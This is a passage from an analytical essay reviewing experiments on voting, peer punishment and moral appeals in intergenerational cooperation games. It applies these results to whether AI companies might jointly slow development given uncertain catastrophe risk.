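If the players' choices had stayed the same, the voting rule would have raised the success rate from 15% to 81%. The increase in cooperators then takes it to 99%. How much each change contributes depends on which is counted first. If the share of cooperators had first risen to 88% under free choice, success would have gone from 15% to 53%, and the voting rule would have added the remaining 46 points. Either way, the rule accounts for more than half of the total increase.

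In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) used people's actual choices to try to separate the two effects. In their version, the group limit was 40 units and there was a 70% chance that another group would follow. Two of the ten first groups stayed within the limit when players chose freely, compared with nine of ten when they voted.

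The researchers then treated the amounts taken by people who had chosen freely as if they had been votes. In simulated sequences of groups, this raised the success rate from 19% to only 33%, while groups of real voters succeeded 90% of the time. By these figures, most of the improvement came from people choosing differently when they voted.

That conclusion depends heavily on ten people. After the first generation, the simulation uses only players from later groups, and in the free-choice condition only two later groups, with ten players in total, had inherited a full pool. The published rates imply that four of those ten cooperated, compared with 27 of the 50 players in the first groups. If we instead count the first groups' choices as votes and apply the majority formula, the success rate is about 57%. The voting rule would then account for roughly half of the rise from 20% to 90%.

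Reassurance about the other players doesn't fully explain why voters and free choosers behaved differently. Participants also predicted what the rest of their group would do, and voters proposed less than free choosers with the same expectations took. Balmford and colleagues estimate the difference at about 3 units for someone who expects everyone else to take nothing. For someone who expects the others to take 10 each, the same equation gives about 1.7. We would expect such a difference if voting for restraint requires less sacrifice than restraint itself.

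Voting also helped when players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units. Of the groups that had a full pool, 85% passed one on under voting and 23% under free choice. With a known limit, the figures were 88% and 17%. However, the real limit was always 40, so five people who received 8 units each saved their pool but would have lost it if the limit had been 30. Uncertainty did not stop people from voting for restraint, but the experiment does not show whether they would leave enough of a margin if the real limit could be anywhere in the range.

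### When the majority prefers the money

A binding vote gives the majority what it wants, which may harm later groups. Katsuki and Hizen (2020), in *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, studied 144 students in Japan who voted in groups of three, with six groups in each sequence. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for every group that followed. Each later group faced the same kind of choice.

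The students mostly voted for the larger sum. Katsuki and Hizen used their votes to simulate 50 million sequences of six groups. In about 90% of these, at most one of the six groups made the sustainable choice. Giving some or all voters an extra vote to cast for later groups led to more sustainable choices, but they remained uncommon.

The payoffs may explain part of the contrast with Hauser's game, where a group that gave up 50 units could leave the next group 100 instead of nothing. In the Japanese game, a group that gave up 900 yen left the next group 900 yen better off. The total benefit was larger because all the later groups gained too, but the instructions did not give the number of later groups. A greedy choice also reduced later earnings gradually instead of wiping them out at once. The students may also have been less generous than the American participants. Whatever the reason,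 voting can't protect later groups when most voters don't want to protect them.

### When the vote binds only some of the group

Hauser and colleagues ran another 20 pools in which the vote bound only three of the five players. Each of these three received the median of their three proposals. The other two took as much as they liked, without learning the result of the vote.

Under partial voting, 14 of the 20 first groups stayed within the limit, compared with four under free choice and every first group under full voting. Over all generations, 32% of groups kept the pool going. Hauser and colleagues then simulated 10,000 pools for each rule by drawing at random from the participants' decisions. After 15 generations, 84% of pools survived under full voting and 1.5% under partial voting.

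The gap is so wide because small differences compound. A pool has about a 1.5% chance of lasting 15 generations if each group has roughly a 75% chance of saving it. To reach 84%, each group needs a success rate of about 99%. (The simulated pools did slightly worse than the real ones because random regrouping sometimes puts three greedy voters together.)

The simple calculation shows why two free players lower the success rate so much. With 68% cooperators, the chance of a cooperative majority among the three voters is about 76%. The chance that both free players also cooperate is 0.68², or 46%, and multiplying the two gives a success rate of 35%.

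The first groups did twice as well as that. This may be partly because some players took less than 10 units, which made up for someone who took more. There may also have been more cooperators than under free choice. With 88% cooperators, the calculation gives 74%, close to the 70% observed. In a blog post about the experiment, Hauser and colleagues called partial voting "just about as bad" as no voting. That is a fair description of where the pools end up after many generations, but it understates the rule's effect on any single group.

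The three voters could in principle save the pool by themselves. If they expected both free players to take 20 units, they could vote for 3 units each, and the group would take 49 in total. But each voter would then give up 17 units while the free players gave up nothing, and the voters would have to guess in advance how much the free players would take.

### Fining members of one's own group

Where no authority can enforce a vote, people may still be able to penalise one another. In experiments where cooperation benefits the players themselves, peer punishment often raises cooperation. Players pay to reduce the earnings of someone in their group, usually a person who contributed little. It is less obvious that anyone would pay to punish someone who harmed only later groups.

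Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, tested this with 420 students at two German universities. Each session had four groups of three. Members of the first group received €10 each and decided how much to pay into a group account, which returned nothing to them. If they paid in at least €15 in total, the second group received €10 each and faced the same choice. If they paid in less, every later group got nothing. The fourth group made no decision, and its members earned €5 each if the third group had paid enough.

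In 18 of the 35 sessions, the players saw what each member of their group had paid and could then punish one another. A player could pay €1 to take €3 from another member, up to twice per person. Nobody could punish members of earlier or later groups.

| Generation that received money | Without punishment (17 sessions) | With punishment (18 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 29% | 56% |
| Third | 12% | 28% |
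| Fourth | 0% | 17% |

The results without punishment were close to those of the original game, even though the groups were smaller, the stakes were higher and the players gave money instead of taking it. In both games, 68% of players cooperated.

More sessions reached each later generation when punishment was available. Lohse and Waichman report that chance would produce an overall difference this large only about 2% of the time, but their test treats the generations within a session as independent, even though one failure rules out every later success. Counting each session once, by how far it got, raises that probability to about 9%. A benefit from punishment is plausible but much less certain than the benefit of a binding vote.

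Each student played only once and paid before any fines, so only the threat of a fine could change behaviour. The threat seems to have raised the share of cooperators modestly, from 68% to 79%, though the difference could be due to chance. Even a modest rise matters in a group of three, because the chance that all three cooperate is 31% at the lower rate and 49% at the higher one.

Some students were willing to pay to punish low contributors who had cost them nothing. In first-generation groups that missed the €15 target, 42% of members fined someone, usually a person who had paid less than the others. More than 90% of the students who explained their fines gave reasons related to fairness to later groups. In third-generation groups that missed the target, nobody fined anyone. Success there would have cost €15 and brought the last group only €15.

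Fines and fees used up most of what the extra cooperation had gained. Going by the published averages, the 12 players in a session earned about €26 between them without punishment. With punishment, they earned about €33 before fines and fees of about €5, which left about €28. Lohse and Waichman found no significant difference in average earnings. Both totals are below the €30 that the first group would have earned by keeping everything, and well below the €60 available if every group had paid exactly €15. Punishment did spread the money across more generations, which matters if you care about fairness as well as the total.

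### Who could bind the minority?

In the summary of *A caring majority secures the future*, a commentary on the voting experiment, the economist Louis Putterman (2014) wrote that people pass resources on only when majority rule curbs free-riders. "Only" is too strong, since four of the 20 free-choice groups also succeeded, but he is right to emphasize rules that bind everyone. He told Courtney Coelho, in an interview for Brown University, that most people will make the sacrifice if they can be sure that others are making it too. He gave limits on burning coal and fuel-efficiency standards as examples. A selfish minority will try to get around such rules, but fines can give them a reason to comply.

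His examples depend on a government that can pass a law and collect the fines. Many problems that affect later generations cross borders, and no authority can force a dissenting state to accept a majority's decision. A reader of Hauser's blog post objected that, without a world government, partial voting is the realistic model of international politics, so the experiment gives grounds for pessimism. Hauser and colleagues themselves compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and conclude that votes binding only some of the parties have little power.

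The objection is strong, because the experimenters imposed a binding rule and states have no one to do that for them. Players could not leave the group or ignore the result, and nobody asked them to agree to the rule beforehand. A state that expects to lose the vote has good reason to stay out of the treaty, and it would then be in the same position as the two free players. The experiment therefore shows what a binding agreement could achieve once it exists, but not how to get reluctant states to sign one.

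The voters also represented only themselves. Balmford and colleagues point out that governments act on behalf of whole populations, with unequal resources and different views of what they owe to the future. They cite a 2016 experiment by Milinski and colleagues as evidence that cooperation can fall when elected representatives make the decisions.

Peer punishment seems better suited to a world without a central authority, which is why Lohse and Waichman studied it. Trade sanctions are a rough equivalent. But the experimenters automatically took the €3 from the punished player, and the game ended before anyone could retaliate. A state has to enforce its own sanctions and may face sanctions in return, so punishment between states could cost more and deter less than it did in the laboratory.

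Within a country, voting and punishment can work together. In *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, DeCaro, Janssen and Lee had 40 groups harvest a shared resource that benefited the players themselves. Groups cooperated most when they voted on their own conservation rules and could fine people who broke them, and they kept cooperating after the fines ended. Groups cooperated least when they could enforce rules they had not voted on. If the same holds when later groups benefit, Putterman's regulators will do better enforcing rules that people have chosen.

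### Do democracies have more sustainable energy policies?

Hauser and colleagues looked for a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They compared the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2012 democracy scores for 128 countries with World Energy's 2013 index of energy sustainability. More democratic countries tended to score higher on sustainability, and differences in democracy accounted for 36% of the variation in sustainability scores. The association shrank by about 60% once the researchers allowed for national income, inequality, corruption and several other factors.

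The energy index is a doubtful measure of concern for later generations. It combines environmental performance with the security and affordability of a country's energy supply, so a government can raise its score by giving today's citizens cheap and reliable power. The environmental part is more relevant. Democracy accounted for 21% of the variation in it, and adjusting for the other factors barely changed the association. But it covers energy efficiency and low-carbon supply, which can also save money or reduce air pollution for people alive now.

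The comparison also does not show that democracy causes better policy, as Hauser and colleagues acknowledge. Balmford and colleagues suggest that societies already inclined to cooperate may be more likely to become democracies. National elections are very different from median voting, because citizens choose between parties on many issues at once and rarely vote on how much of a resource to use. Tracking countries before and after they become more or less democratic would be a better test, though such changes often bring economic upheaval that also affects energy use.

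## Can messages or a voice for future people raise cooperation?

Votes and fines work only if somebody can enforce them, so researchers have also looked for ways to make people more willing to cooperate. They have given players texts about death and duty, asked one member of a group to speak for people not yet born, let children watch their parents decide, and told players who would come after them. Many of these interventions helped, usually modestly. But in most experiments, people decided alone or a group made one joint choice, so players did not have to trust one another to reach a threshold.

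### Appeals to legacy

Hurlstone and colleagues tested moral appeals in a third condition of their Australian climate game. A successful group again paid for 72 trees, but the players also read a text of about 250 words before rounds 1, 4 and 7. One text was about the certainty of death and how people's actions outlast them. Another described future generations as helpless and completely in the power of the present one. The third described the sacrifices of Allied soldiers in the Second World War and presented climate action as a chance to do as much for later generations. The order of the texts varied between groups.

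All three texts appealed to what psychologists call the legacy motive, the wish to have an effect that lasts beyond one's own life. Hurlstone and colleagues consider this motive largely selfish. Someone who expects to be remembered well gains a sense of meaning and some comfort about death, so a sacrifice for distant strangers also benefits the giver now.

Seven of the ten groups that read the texts reached the $120 target, compared with two of the ten that played for trees without reading them. Average group contributions rose from $77.20 to $105.20. Of the 60 choices players made in a game, the average number that were to pay nothing fell from 29 to about 18, and the $2 fair share became the most common choice. The three groups that failed despite reading the texts paid in at most $71 on average, about as far short of the target as the groups that failed without them.

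Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that the texts led players to expect more cooperation from one another. Conditional cooperators who assumed everyone was reading the same appeal had some reason to think the others would contribute their share. The texts may also have made players value the trees more. Either change would make contributing seem more worthwhile.

With only ten groups in each condition, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 7% that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as seven successes against two. If one of the seven successful groups had failed, that probability would be 17%. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from almost nothing to more than 70 percentage points. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only a large gap can be distinguished from chance.

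Every group that received texts read all three, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered. Hurlstone and colleagues compared what groups paid in after each text with a baseline of $23.16 from groups without texts. Groups paid in $32.00 after the text on death, $34.00 after the one on power and $39.20 after the one on past generations. The baseline is too low, because it covers three average rounds of giving, while one text in every game was followed by four rounds. A fairer baseline is a third of the $77.20 that groups without texts gave over the full game, or about $25.70. Compared with that, giving was roughly 24% higher after the text on death, 32% higher after the one on power and 52% higher after the one on past generations.

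Even these figures are a poor guide to which text works best. Ten groups cannot be divided evenly among three texts, so at least one text must have come in the longer final stretch in more groups than another. A group's first text could also have affected what it paid after the second.

The experiment also had no condition in which players read neutral texts of the same length. The texts they did read evoked a legacy, but also warned of disaster for the readers' grandchildren and told readers they had a duty to act. Some players may have paid because they could see what the experimenters wanted. The researchers chose not to ask players whether the texts had strengthened the legacy motive, because the question might have revealed their purpose. The results therefore give some evidence that strong moral appeals in general raise cooperation, but little evidence that the legacy motive does.

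*The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* (Zha, Li and Zhang, 2026) reports a later experiment that separated two forms of that motive. In it, 230 people in China did one of three short writing tasks. One encouraged a wish to make a real difference to future people, another encouraged a wish to be remembered well, and the third was a control. Each person then played one generation of an intergenerational goods game with two virtual partners. Each player had 10 tokens, and the next generation could play only if the three together put at least 15 into a "forest" account.

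People who had written about making a difference gave 6.5 tokens on average, compared with 5.7 in the control group. Those who had written about their reputation gave 6.0, but the difference from the control group could be due to chance. Zha and colleagues conclude that only the wish to make a difference helps. However, if the two legacy tasks had the same effect, a gap at least this large between them would still arise about 8% of the time, so the experiment does not show that one works better than the other. The players were also anonymous, as the researchers point out, so they had no reputation to gain.

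In another experiment, with 180 people, Zha and colleagues gave some participants a description of nature that repeatedly used the word "our", to make them feel that nature belonged to them. These readers gave 6.7 tokens on average, compared with 6.3 for people who read a neutral text. The difference is small, and the control groups in the two experiments differed by more. Even without any intervention, the average player gave more than the fair share of 5 tokens, so the results do not show whether these texts could help a group reach a target it would otherwise miss.

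### A voice for later generations

Other researchers have tried to bring the interests of later people into the decision. Most use the intergenerational sustainability dilemma game, which Katsuki and Hizen's voters also played.

In their experiment, the first generation can take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Each time a generation takes the larger sum, both options fall by 900 yen for every later generation. The table shows what five generations would earn.

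| Generation | All take the larger sum | Only the first takes the smaller sum | All take the smaller sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,600 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Second | 2,700 | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| Third | 1,800 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Fourth | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Fifth | 0 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Total | 9,000 | 11,700 | 13,500 |

If the first generation takes the smaller sum, it gives up 900 yen and makes each of the four later generations 900 yen better off, even if they all take the larger sum themselves. In the intergenerational goods game, by contrast, later greed can cancel the sacrifice. Here, the members of each generation also make a single joint choice, so none of them can free-ride on the others.

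In *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016), groups of three discussed this choice for ten minutes. In some groups, one member had to speak for an imaginary future generation. Of these groups, 60% chose the smaller sum, compared with 28% of the others, according to a summary in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

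Kuo and colleagues take this as evidence that the representative also influenced the other two members. But one extra supporter could have produced the same result without changing anybody's mind. Suppose each person favours the smaller sum with a probability of 35% and the majority decides. Three such people would choose the smaller sum 28% of the time. If one of the three always supports it, the group needs only one of the other two to agree, and the chance of that is

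1 − 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 58%.

This is very close to the observed 60%. The calculation is only a rough guide because the groups decided by discussion, but it suggests that much of the benefit could come from giving later generations a seat in the group, and such a seat would help less in a larger group.

The discussions offer some evidence of persuasion. Kuo and colleagues describe an analysis by Timilsina and colleagues, who found that groups with a representative talked more about how to respond to earlier generations and about reasons for considering later ones. The analysis also identified an obstacle, the fear that later generations would not continue the sacrifice. Under the payoffs in the table, that fear should not stop anyone who wants to help, because every later generation gains 900 yen whatever its successors do.

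People generally seem less willing to make sacrifices in this game than in the intergenerational goods game. Inoue, Mifune and Saijo (2023), in *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations regardless of the cost*, put the usual rate of restraint at about 30% in this game and 70% in the intergenerational goods game. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the 30% is for groups and the 70% is for individual players, whose groups mostly failed.

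Inoue and colleagues asked whether players avoid the smaller sum because it costs the other members of their group money and might earn their disapproval. In two studies with 1,237 people in total, each participant judged an imaginary leader who had made the choice for both of them. When participants in the first study did not yet know how the leader would divide the money, they gave an average rating of 5.3 to a leader who had chosen the smaller sum and 4.4 to one who had chosen the larger. They rated the two decisions themselves almost equally. Disapproval therefore seems a poor explanation, though players might still expect to be disapproved of.

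Players can also consider the view of later generations without a representative. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) had Japanese students play the game with one person in each generation. Some first had to imagine being the next player and state what they would want the current one to choose, before making the real decision from their own position.

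Each student made this choice in 36 situations without knowing which one was real. The 55 students who played normally took the smaller sum in 33.7% of their choices, and the 42 who first imagined being the next player did so in 44.5%. When students rather than choices are compared, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the exercise had no effect. Counting all 3,492 choices separately makes the difference seem much more certain, but this is misleading because each student's 36 choices are related.

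Of the students who took the other perspective, 33% usually divide money generously between themselves and strangers, compared with 55% in the comparison group. Adjusting for this difference raises the estimated effect from 11 percentage points to 16. But Shahen and colleagues measured generosity after the game, so the perspective-taking might have influenced the students' answers, and the larger estimate may not be more accurate.

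The exercise seems to have helped most when the payoffs were close to running out. Shahen and colleagues estimate that, without it, the chance of taking the smaller sum fell from 41% when the payoffs could survive many greedy choices to 27% when they were close to running out, whereas with it the chance stayed between 44% and 47%. Students who played normally were also less likely to take the smaller sum when more of their predecessors had been greedy. Imagining the next player may therefore keep people from giving up when the situation looks bad.

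These methods have had mixed results elsewhere. Shahen and colleagues report that an imaginary representative did not help in field experiments with the general public in Bangladesh. Kuo and colleagues describe an effect among rural Bangladeshis but little among city dwellers. Kotani and Saijo carried out that research with Shahrier and co-wrote the paper with Shahen, so that paper's account probably deserves more weight. Kuo and colleagues also describe a study in which imagining future generations did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations, whether these worked on short-term or long-term problems.

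Their own survey in Taiwan had a more encouraging result. About half of the 950 respondents answered five open questions about the lives of future generations before choosing among climate policies. This made them 11% more likely to prefer a carbon tax to the existing policy. But respondents did not have to pay the tax, and all received the same shopping voucher whatever they chose. The survey therefore measured opinions about a tax, which are much easier to change than decisions to give up money.

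### Children, personal stakes and group identity

Decision makers may also care more about future people when they feel personally connected to them. Fornwagner and Hauser (2021), in *Climate Action for (My) Children*, recruited 368 parents in public places in Innsbruck, Austria, each with a child aged 7 to 14. Each parent received €69 and could spend any part of it on planting trees nearby, at €1.50 per tree. Parents decided alone or while an adult stranger, an unrelated child or their own child watched.

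| Who watched | Average number of trees, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 37.1 |
| An adult stranger | 37.1 |
| An unrelated child | 38.2 |
| The parent's own child | 39.6 |

Parents planted the most trees when their own child watched, but chance could easily explain the differences. In the comparisons they had specified in advance, Fornwagner and Hauser found no reliable effect of being watched by one's own child rather than another child, by a child rather than an adult, or by anyone at all. When they controlled for education, employment and other characteristics, the effect of being watched by one's own child grew to 3.7 trees and was close to statistically significant.

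The effect was larger among the 312 parents with a high school diploma. Among the 51 without one, an unrelated child seemed to make the most difference. Because the smaller group had so few parents and the two groups showed opposite patterns, these results are better treated as ideas for another experiment. The children could also do little to raise spending, because two thirds of the parents spent all their money on trees.

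The parents spent 83% of their money on trees, whereas groups playing for trees in the 2013 climate game contributed only 24%. The parents differed in many ways from the climate game's players, and some may have looked forward to walking in the new forest. Every €1.50 they spent was also certain to plant a tree, whatever anyone else did, while a contribution in the climate game was wasted if the group fell short of its target.

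A more direct way to create a personal connection is to let players benefit from their own restraint. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, studied 430 students in Singapore in groups of five. Each choice followed the rules of the original intergenerational goods game, except that an overused pool refilled to 70 points out of 100 instead of being lost. The researchers told half of the groups that they had a 50% chance of inheriting the pool themselves in the next part of the game.

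With this stake in the future, 46% of students took 10 points or fewer, compared with 36% without it. The increase was modest, but the incentive was also small. If the next group shared its pool equally, overuse would leave each member with 14 points instead of 20. Students had a 50% chance of being in that group, so their expected loss was 3 points. A selfish player would still prefer to take 20 points now rather than 10, even if that choice alone decided whether the pool refilled.

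Chang and colleagues also played sounds in the laboratory. Students with a stake in the future took less than those without one when they heard nature sounds or nothing, but more when they heard café chatter. The researchers suggest that the chatter made students feel they were sharing the pool with a crowd, so they doubted it would last and saw less reason to protect it.

This explanation fits the idea that doubt about others can cancel concern for the future, but the researchers did not ask the students how many people they had in mind or how much they expected those people to take. Each combination of stake and sound had only 14 or 15 groups, so the unexpected reversal in one combination needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Chang and colleagues also call for more studies.

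After the single choice, the same students played a five-round version in which they could take up to 4 points per round and see the group's running total. Only about 8% of them took 10 points or fewer overall, and roughly half the groups had passed the limit by the third round. Watching the pool shrink seems to have discouraged those who wanted to save it. Across both versions, all but one group took too much.

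People may also care more about later generations if they see them as part of their own group. In *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025) divided 1,393 online participants into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant then played one generation of the sustainability dilemma game alone. A second study, with 1,781 Japanese participants, described the later players as Japanese or Chinese.

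| Later players | Took the smaller sum, painting groups | Took the smaller sum, national groups |
|---|---|---|
| From the participant's own group | 58% | 54% |
| Group not stated | 49% | 42% |
| From the other group | 41% | 27% |

The pattern was the same in both studies, and the samples are large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. However, little or no money was at stake. In the painting study, choosing the smaller sum cost a participant 45 pence, and the researchers paid only one participant in ten, so the average cost was 4.5 pence. The study of national groups involved no payments. Participants only imagined playing the game, so the 27% partly reflects what Japanese people are willing to say about Chinese people.

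Participants who took the smaller sum for their own group also reported feeling more responsible for later players. Imada and colleagues think this sense of responsibility explains the effect. But participants answered the responsibility questions after choosing, and someone who has just made a sacrifice may describe it as a duty.

Given these findings, campaigns about global problems may gain support by appealing to people to protect their own country's descendants, but may lose it by appealing on behalf of people in a distant country. Imada and colleagues therefore suggest describing climate change as a local problem. They did not test an appeal on behalf of everyone in the future, which might avoid favouring one group over another.

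### From individual choices to group success

An intervention that works on people deciding alone may work less well in a group, because each member also has to believe that the others will do their part. Some experiments tested this much more than others.

| Experiment | Who decided | Was there a threshold? | Result with the intervention | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurlstone and colleagues, texts on legacy | Six players, separately | Yes | 7 of 10 groups succeeded | 2 of 10 |
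| Chang and colleagues, chance of inheriting the pool | Five players, separately | Yes | 46% of players took 10 points or fewer | 36% |
| Zha and colleagues, writing about making a difference | One player with two virtual partners | Yes | 6.5 tokens given | 5.7 |
| Kamijo and colleagues, imaginary representative | Three players, jointly | No | 60% of groups took the smaller sum | 28% |
| Shahen and colleagues, taking the next player's view | One player | No | 44.5% of choices were for the smaller sum | 33.7% |
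| Fornwagner and Hauser, own child watching | One parent | No | 39.6 trees | 37.1 |
| Imada and colleagues, later players from the same painting group | One player | No | 58% took the smaller sum | 49% |

In Bayle and colleagues' model, an appeal that raises a player's concern for the future may not change the player's choice in a group if the player has little confidence in the others. A player takes 10 units instead of 20 only if concern multiplied by confidence reaches 0.25. Suppose an appeal raises concern from 0.6 to 0.8. If confidence is 0.3, the product rises from 0.18 to 0.24, and the player still takes 20 units. With a confidence of 0.4, it rises from 0.24 to 0.32, so the player takes 10 instead.

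An appeal might also have a larger effect in a group than on isolated people if it makes members expect more restraint from one another. Hurlstone and colleagues explain their result this way, but they did not ask players what they expected.

The threshold also limits what a modest change in individual choices can achieve. If all five players must cooperate, raising the share of cooperators from 36% to 46%, as in Singapore, raises a group's chance of success from about 0.6% to 2%. The same ten-point rise starting from 68% would raise that chance from 15% to 29%. This helps explain why Chang and colleagues found more restraint among players even though almost every group still took too much.

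Messages might achieve more when combined with a binding vote, which needs only a majority. Suppose an appeal raised the share of people who favour restraint from 49% to 58%, the difference that shared group membership made in the painting study. If five people each decided independently, the chance that all of them would hold back would rise from 3% to 7%. Under a binding majority vote, the chance that the group would hold back would rise from 48% to 65%. None of the experiments in the table tried this combination, but Hurlstone and colleagues suggest something similar. They argue that persuasion is not enough by itself, but hope it can win public support for treaties and trade penalties that would make cooperation worthwhile.

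## How far do these results apply to restraint in AI development?

A sound laboratory result can still be a poor guide to policy if the game leaves out something that matters in the real decision. *How Well do Economic Games Model Collective Climate Action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) examines 165 studies that used cooperation games to study climate change and identifies seven such gaps. Most of them are about as large for AI as for climate policy.

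In most of the studies (148), players began with no established level of cooperation, and in 141 they could not communicate. AI companies, however, are already competing, and their leaders can make public promises. Communication often raises cooperation in games, so games without it may underestimate how much AI companies would cooperate. But the companies' history of competition could make their promises harder to believe.

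Players cooperated by giving money to a common fund in 107 studies and by limiting what they took from a common pool in 31. An AI company that holds back a model instead gives up income from something it built itself, and its managers may not feel that releasing the model would take anything from anyone. Players in a game also all cooperate in the same way, whereas a company can delay a release, a government can restrict the sale of chips and an engineer can turn down a job. Conditional cooperators, who need to see others doing their part, may not recognise such different acts as parts of one effort.

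The rewards also differ, because most games pay players in cash for reaching an abstract goal instead of providing a real public good. Martin and colleagues cite two studies that compared people's choices in a game with their donations to buy carbon credits, and both suggest that cooperation in games may be a poor predictor of climate action. Players also see exactly how their choices affect the group, whereas outside the laboratory, emissions are a side effect of driving or heating a house, and the risk from AI is a side effect of building a product.

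In 70 of the studies, players tried to prevent a single catastrophe, usually by reaching a fixed threshold. This design simplifies climate change, whose damage has already begun and varies from place to place. It may suit AI better, since many people who want restraint fear one irreversible disaster, though nobody knows what would be enough to prevent it.

Martin and colleagues suggest asking whether a game has the same basic incentives and information as the policy problem. The table applies that test to AI.

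| | 2013 game, next-day cash | 2013 game, trees | Intergenerational goods game | AI restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The players | The players | The players | AI companies, and people who would have used the technology sooner |
| Who gains | The players | The wider public | Later groups | Everyone alive when the harm would have struck, and their descendants |
| When | The next day | Over decades | When the next group plays | Perhaps within years, perhaps after decades |
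| Do players know the threshold? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can a group recover from failure? | No | No | No | Not from extinction, but possibly from smaller disasters |
| Can players see what others do? | Yes, after each round | Yes, after each round | Not before choosing | Partly |

No game in the table matches AI in every row. In two respects, restraint in AI looks harder to achieve than cooperation in any of them. In the climate game, reaching €120 made the endowments completely safe, while restraint in AI can only lower a risk that nobody can measure well. A generous player in that game could also make up for a free-rider by paying more. If the danger comes from the most advanced AI system in the world, a cautious company cannot offset a reckless one by going even slower.

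### The cost of holding back alone

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival companies supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked whether companies that care only about profit would ever slow down without a government forcing them to.

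In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Before any disaster, a company's profit is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is larger than β. To see what a pause costs, suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3, and a year at full speed adds one unit of capability. If each company starts with a profit of 100, the first company's profit after a year would be as follows.

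| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 100 | 74 |
| Company races | 165 | 122 |

A company makes 39% less profit by pausing than by racing, whatever its rival does. Unlike in an ordinary social dilemma, both companies earn more when they both race (122) than when they both pause (100), so only the risk of disaster can make a joint pause worthwhile for them.

How large must that risk be? Suppose it is a constant λ per year whenever capability is ahead of safety, and let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a share of full development speed. Racing for ever gives profits that grow at α − β but could end at any time, and keeping pace with safety gives slower growth, *g*(α − β), without the risk. Both companies do better by keeping pace if

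λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

With the numbers above and safety advancing at half speed, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. The chance of disaster would have to be about 10% a year before restraint was in a company's own interest. Companies that also cared about harm to other people would hold back at a much lower risk.

Fudenberg and Koh find that companies race when the risk is low. When it is high, a pacing strategy is stable and racing is not. In between, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, as in the 2008 climate game at 90% risk. Faster progress on safety and greater patience make restraint easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a company can gain a larger lead by breaking an understanding if it can build a more capable system for some time before its rival notices.

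This result is theoretical and assumes that companies calculate perfectly. But it points to a weakness in comparing AI companies with the players in the climate game. Those players saw every payment after each round, while an AI company that wants to cooperate conditionally may not know whether its rivals have slowed down.

### Would the people who pay live to benefit?

If an AI disaster would otherwise strike within a few years, most people who make sacrifices for restraint now would also be among those it saves, which resembles the cash versions of the 2013 game. The tree version is closer if the danger lies many decades away, because the main beneficiaries are then people not yet born or still very young. Cooperation could be much harder in that case, since most groups in the game reached the target for next-day cash and very few did for trees.

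Shulman and Thornley calculate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that if the United States prevented a global catastrophe in 2035, about 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to people already alive in 2025. So when restraint prevents a catastrophe ten years away, most of the benefit still goes to the people making the sacrifice and their contemporaries.

The benefits of restraint would also take a long time to arrive. In Kölle and Lauer's experiment, a one-year delay halved contributions, and at their median student's discount rate, a euro due in ten years would be worth about 6 cents today. People do not discount at a constant rate over long periods, and they may discount their own survival differently from money. Still, people who would benefit personally from restraint may not behave like the groups that were paid the next day.

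People disagree widely about how soon harm might come. In *full speed ahead* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström, then 58, wrote about his chances of reaching 65 without being killed in an AI catastrophe. He plainly regards death within about seven years as a real possibility but gives no probability.

Economists and philosophers have more often spread the risk over a longer period. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction over about ten years and tests values from 0% to 2%. He considers this conservative because a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers produced median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over a century.

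The figures from Jones and Ord are closer than they look, because a 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1% per decade. Only about a tenth of the danger would then fall within the next ten years, so most of the benefit of removing it would go to later people. Someone who accepts Ord's total but thinks all of the risk falls within the next decade is in a situation much more like the cash condition.

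Forecasts of what AI will be able to do cannot settle whether or when it will cause a catastrophe. Ord reached his 10% estimate by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrived. Two people could agree that such systems are only five years away and still disagree about the chance of catastrophe, or about how long after their arrival it would happen. Shulman and Thornley also cite a 2022 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2059. That forecast does not estimate the chance of harm, and AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. If AI does pose a danger, an earlier arrival would bring that danger closer.

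### Is preventing catastrophe worth it for people now alive?

In the tree condition, players had no selfish reason to contribute. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments do have a reason to reduce catastrophic risks even if future generations count for nothing, because standard cost-benefit analysis would still justify spending much more on it.

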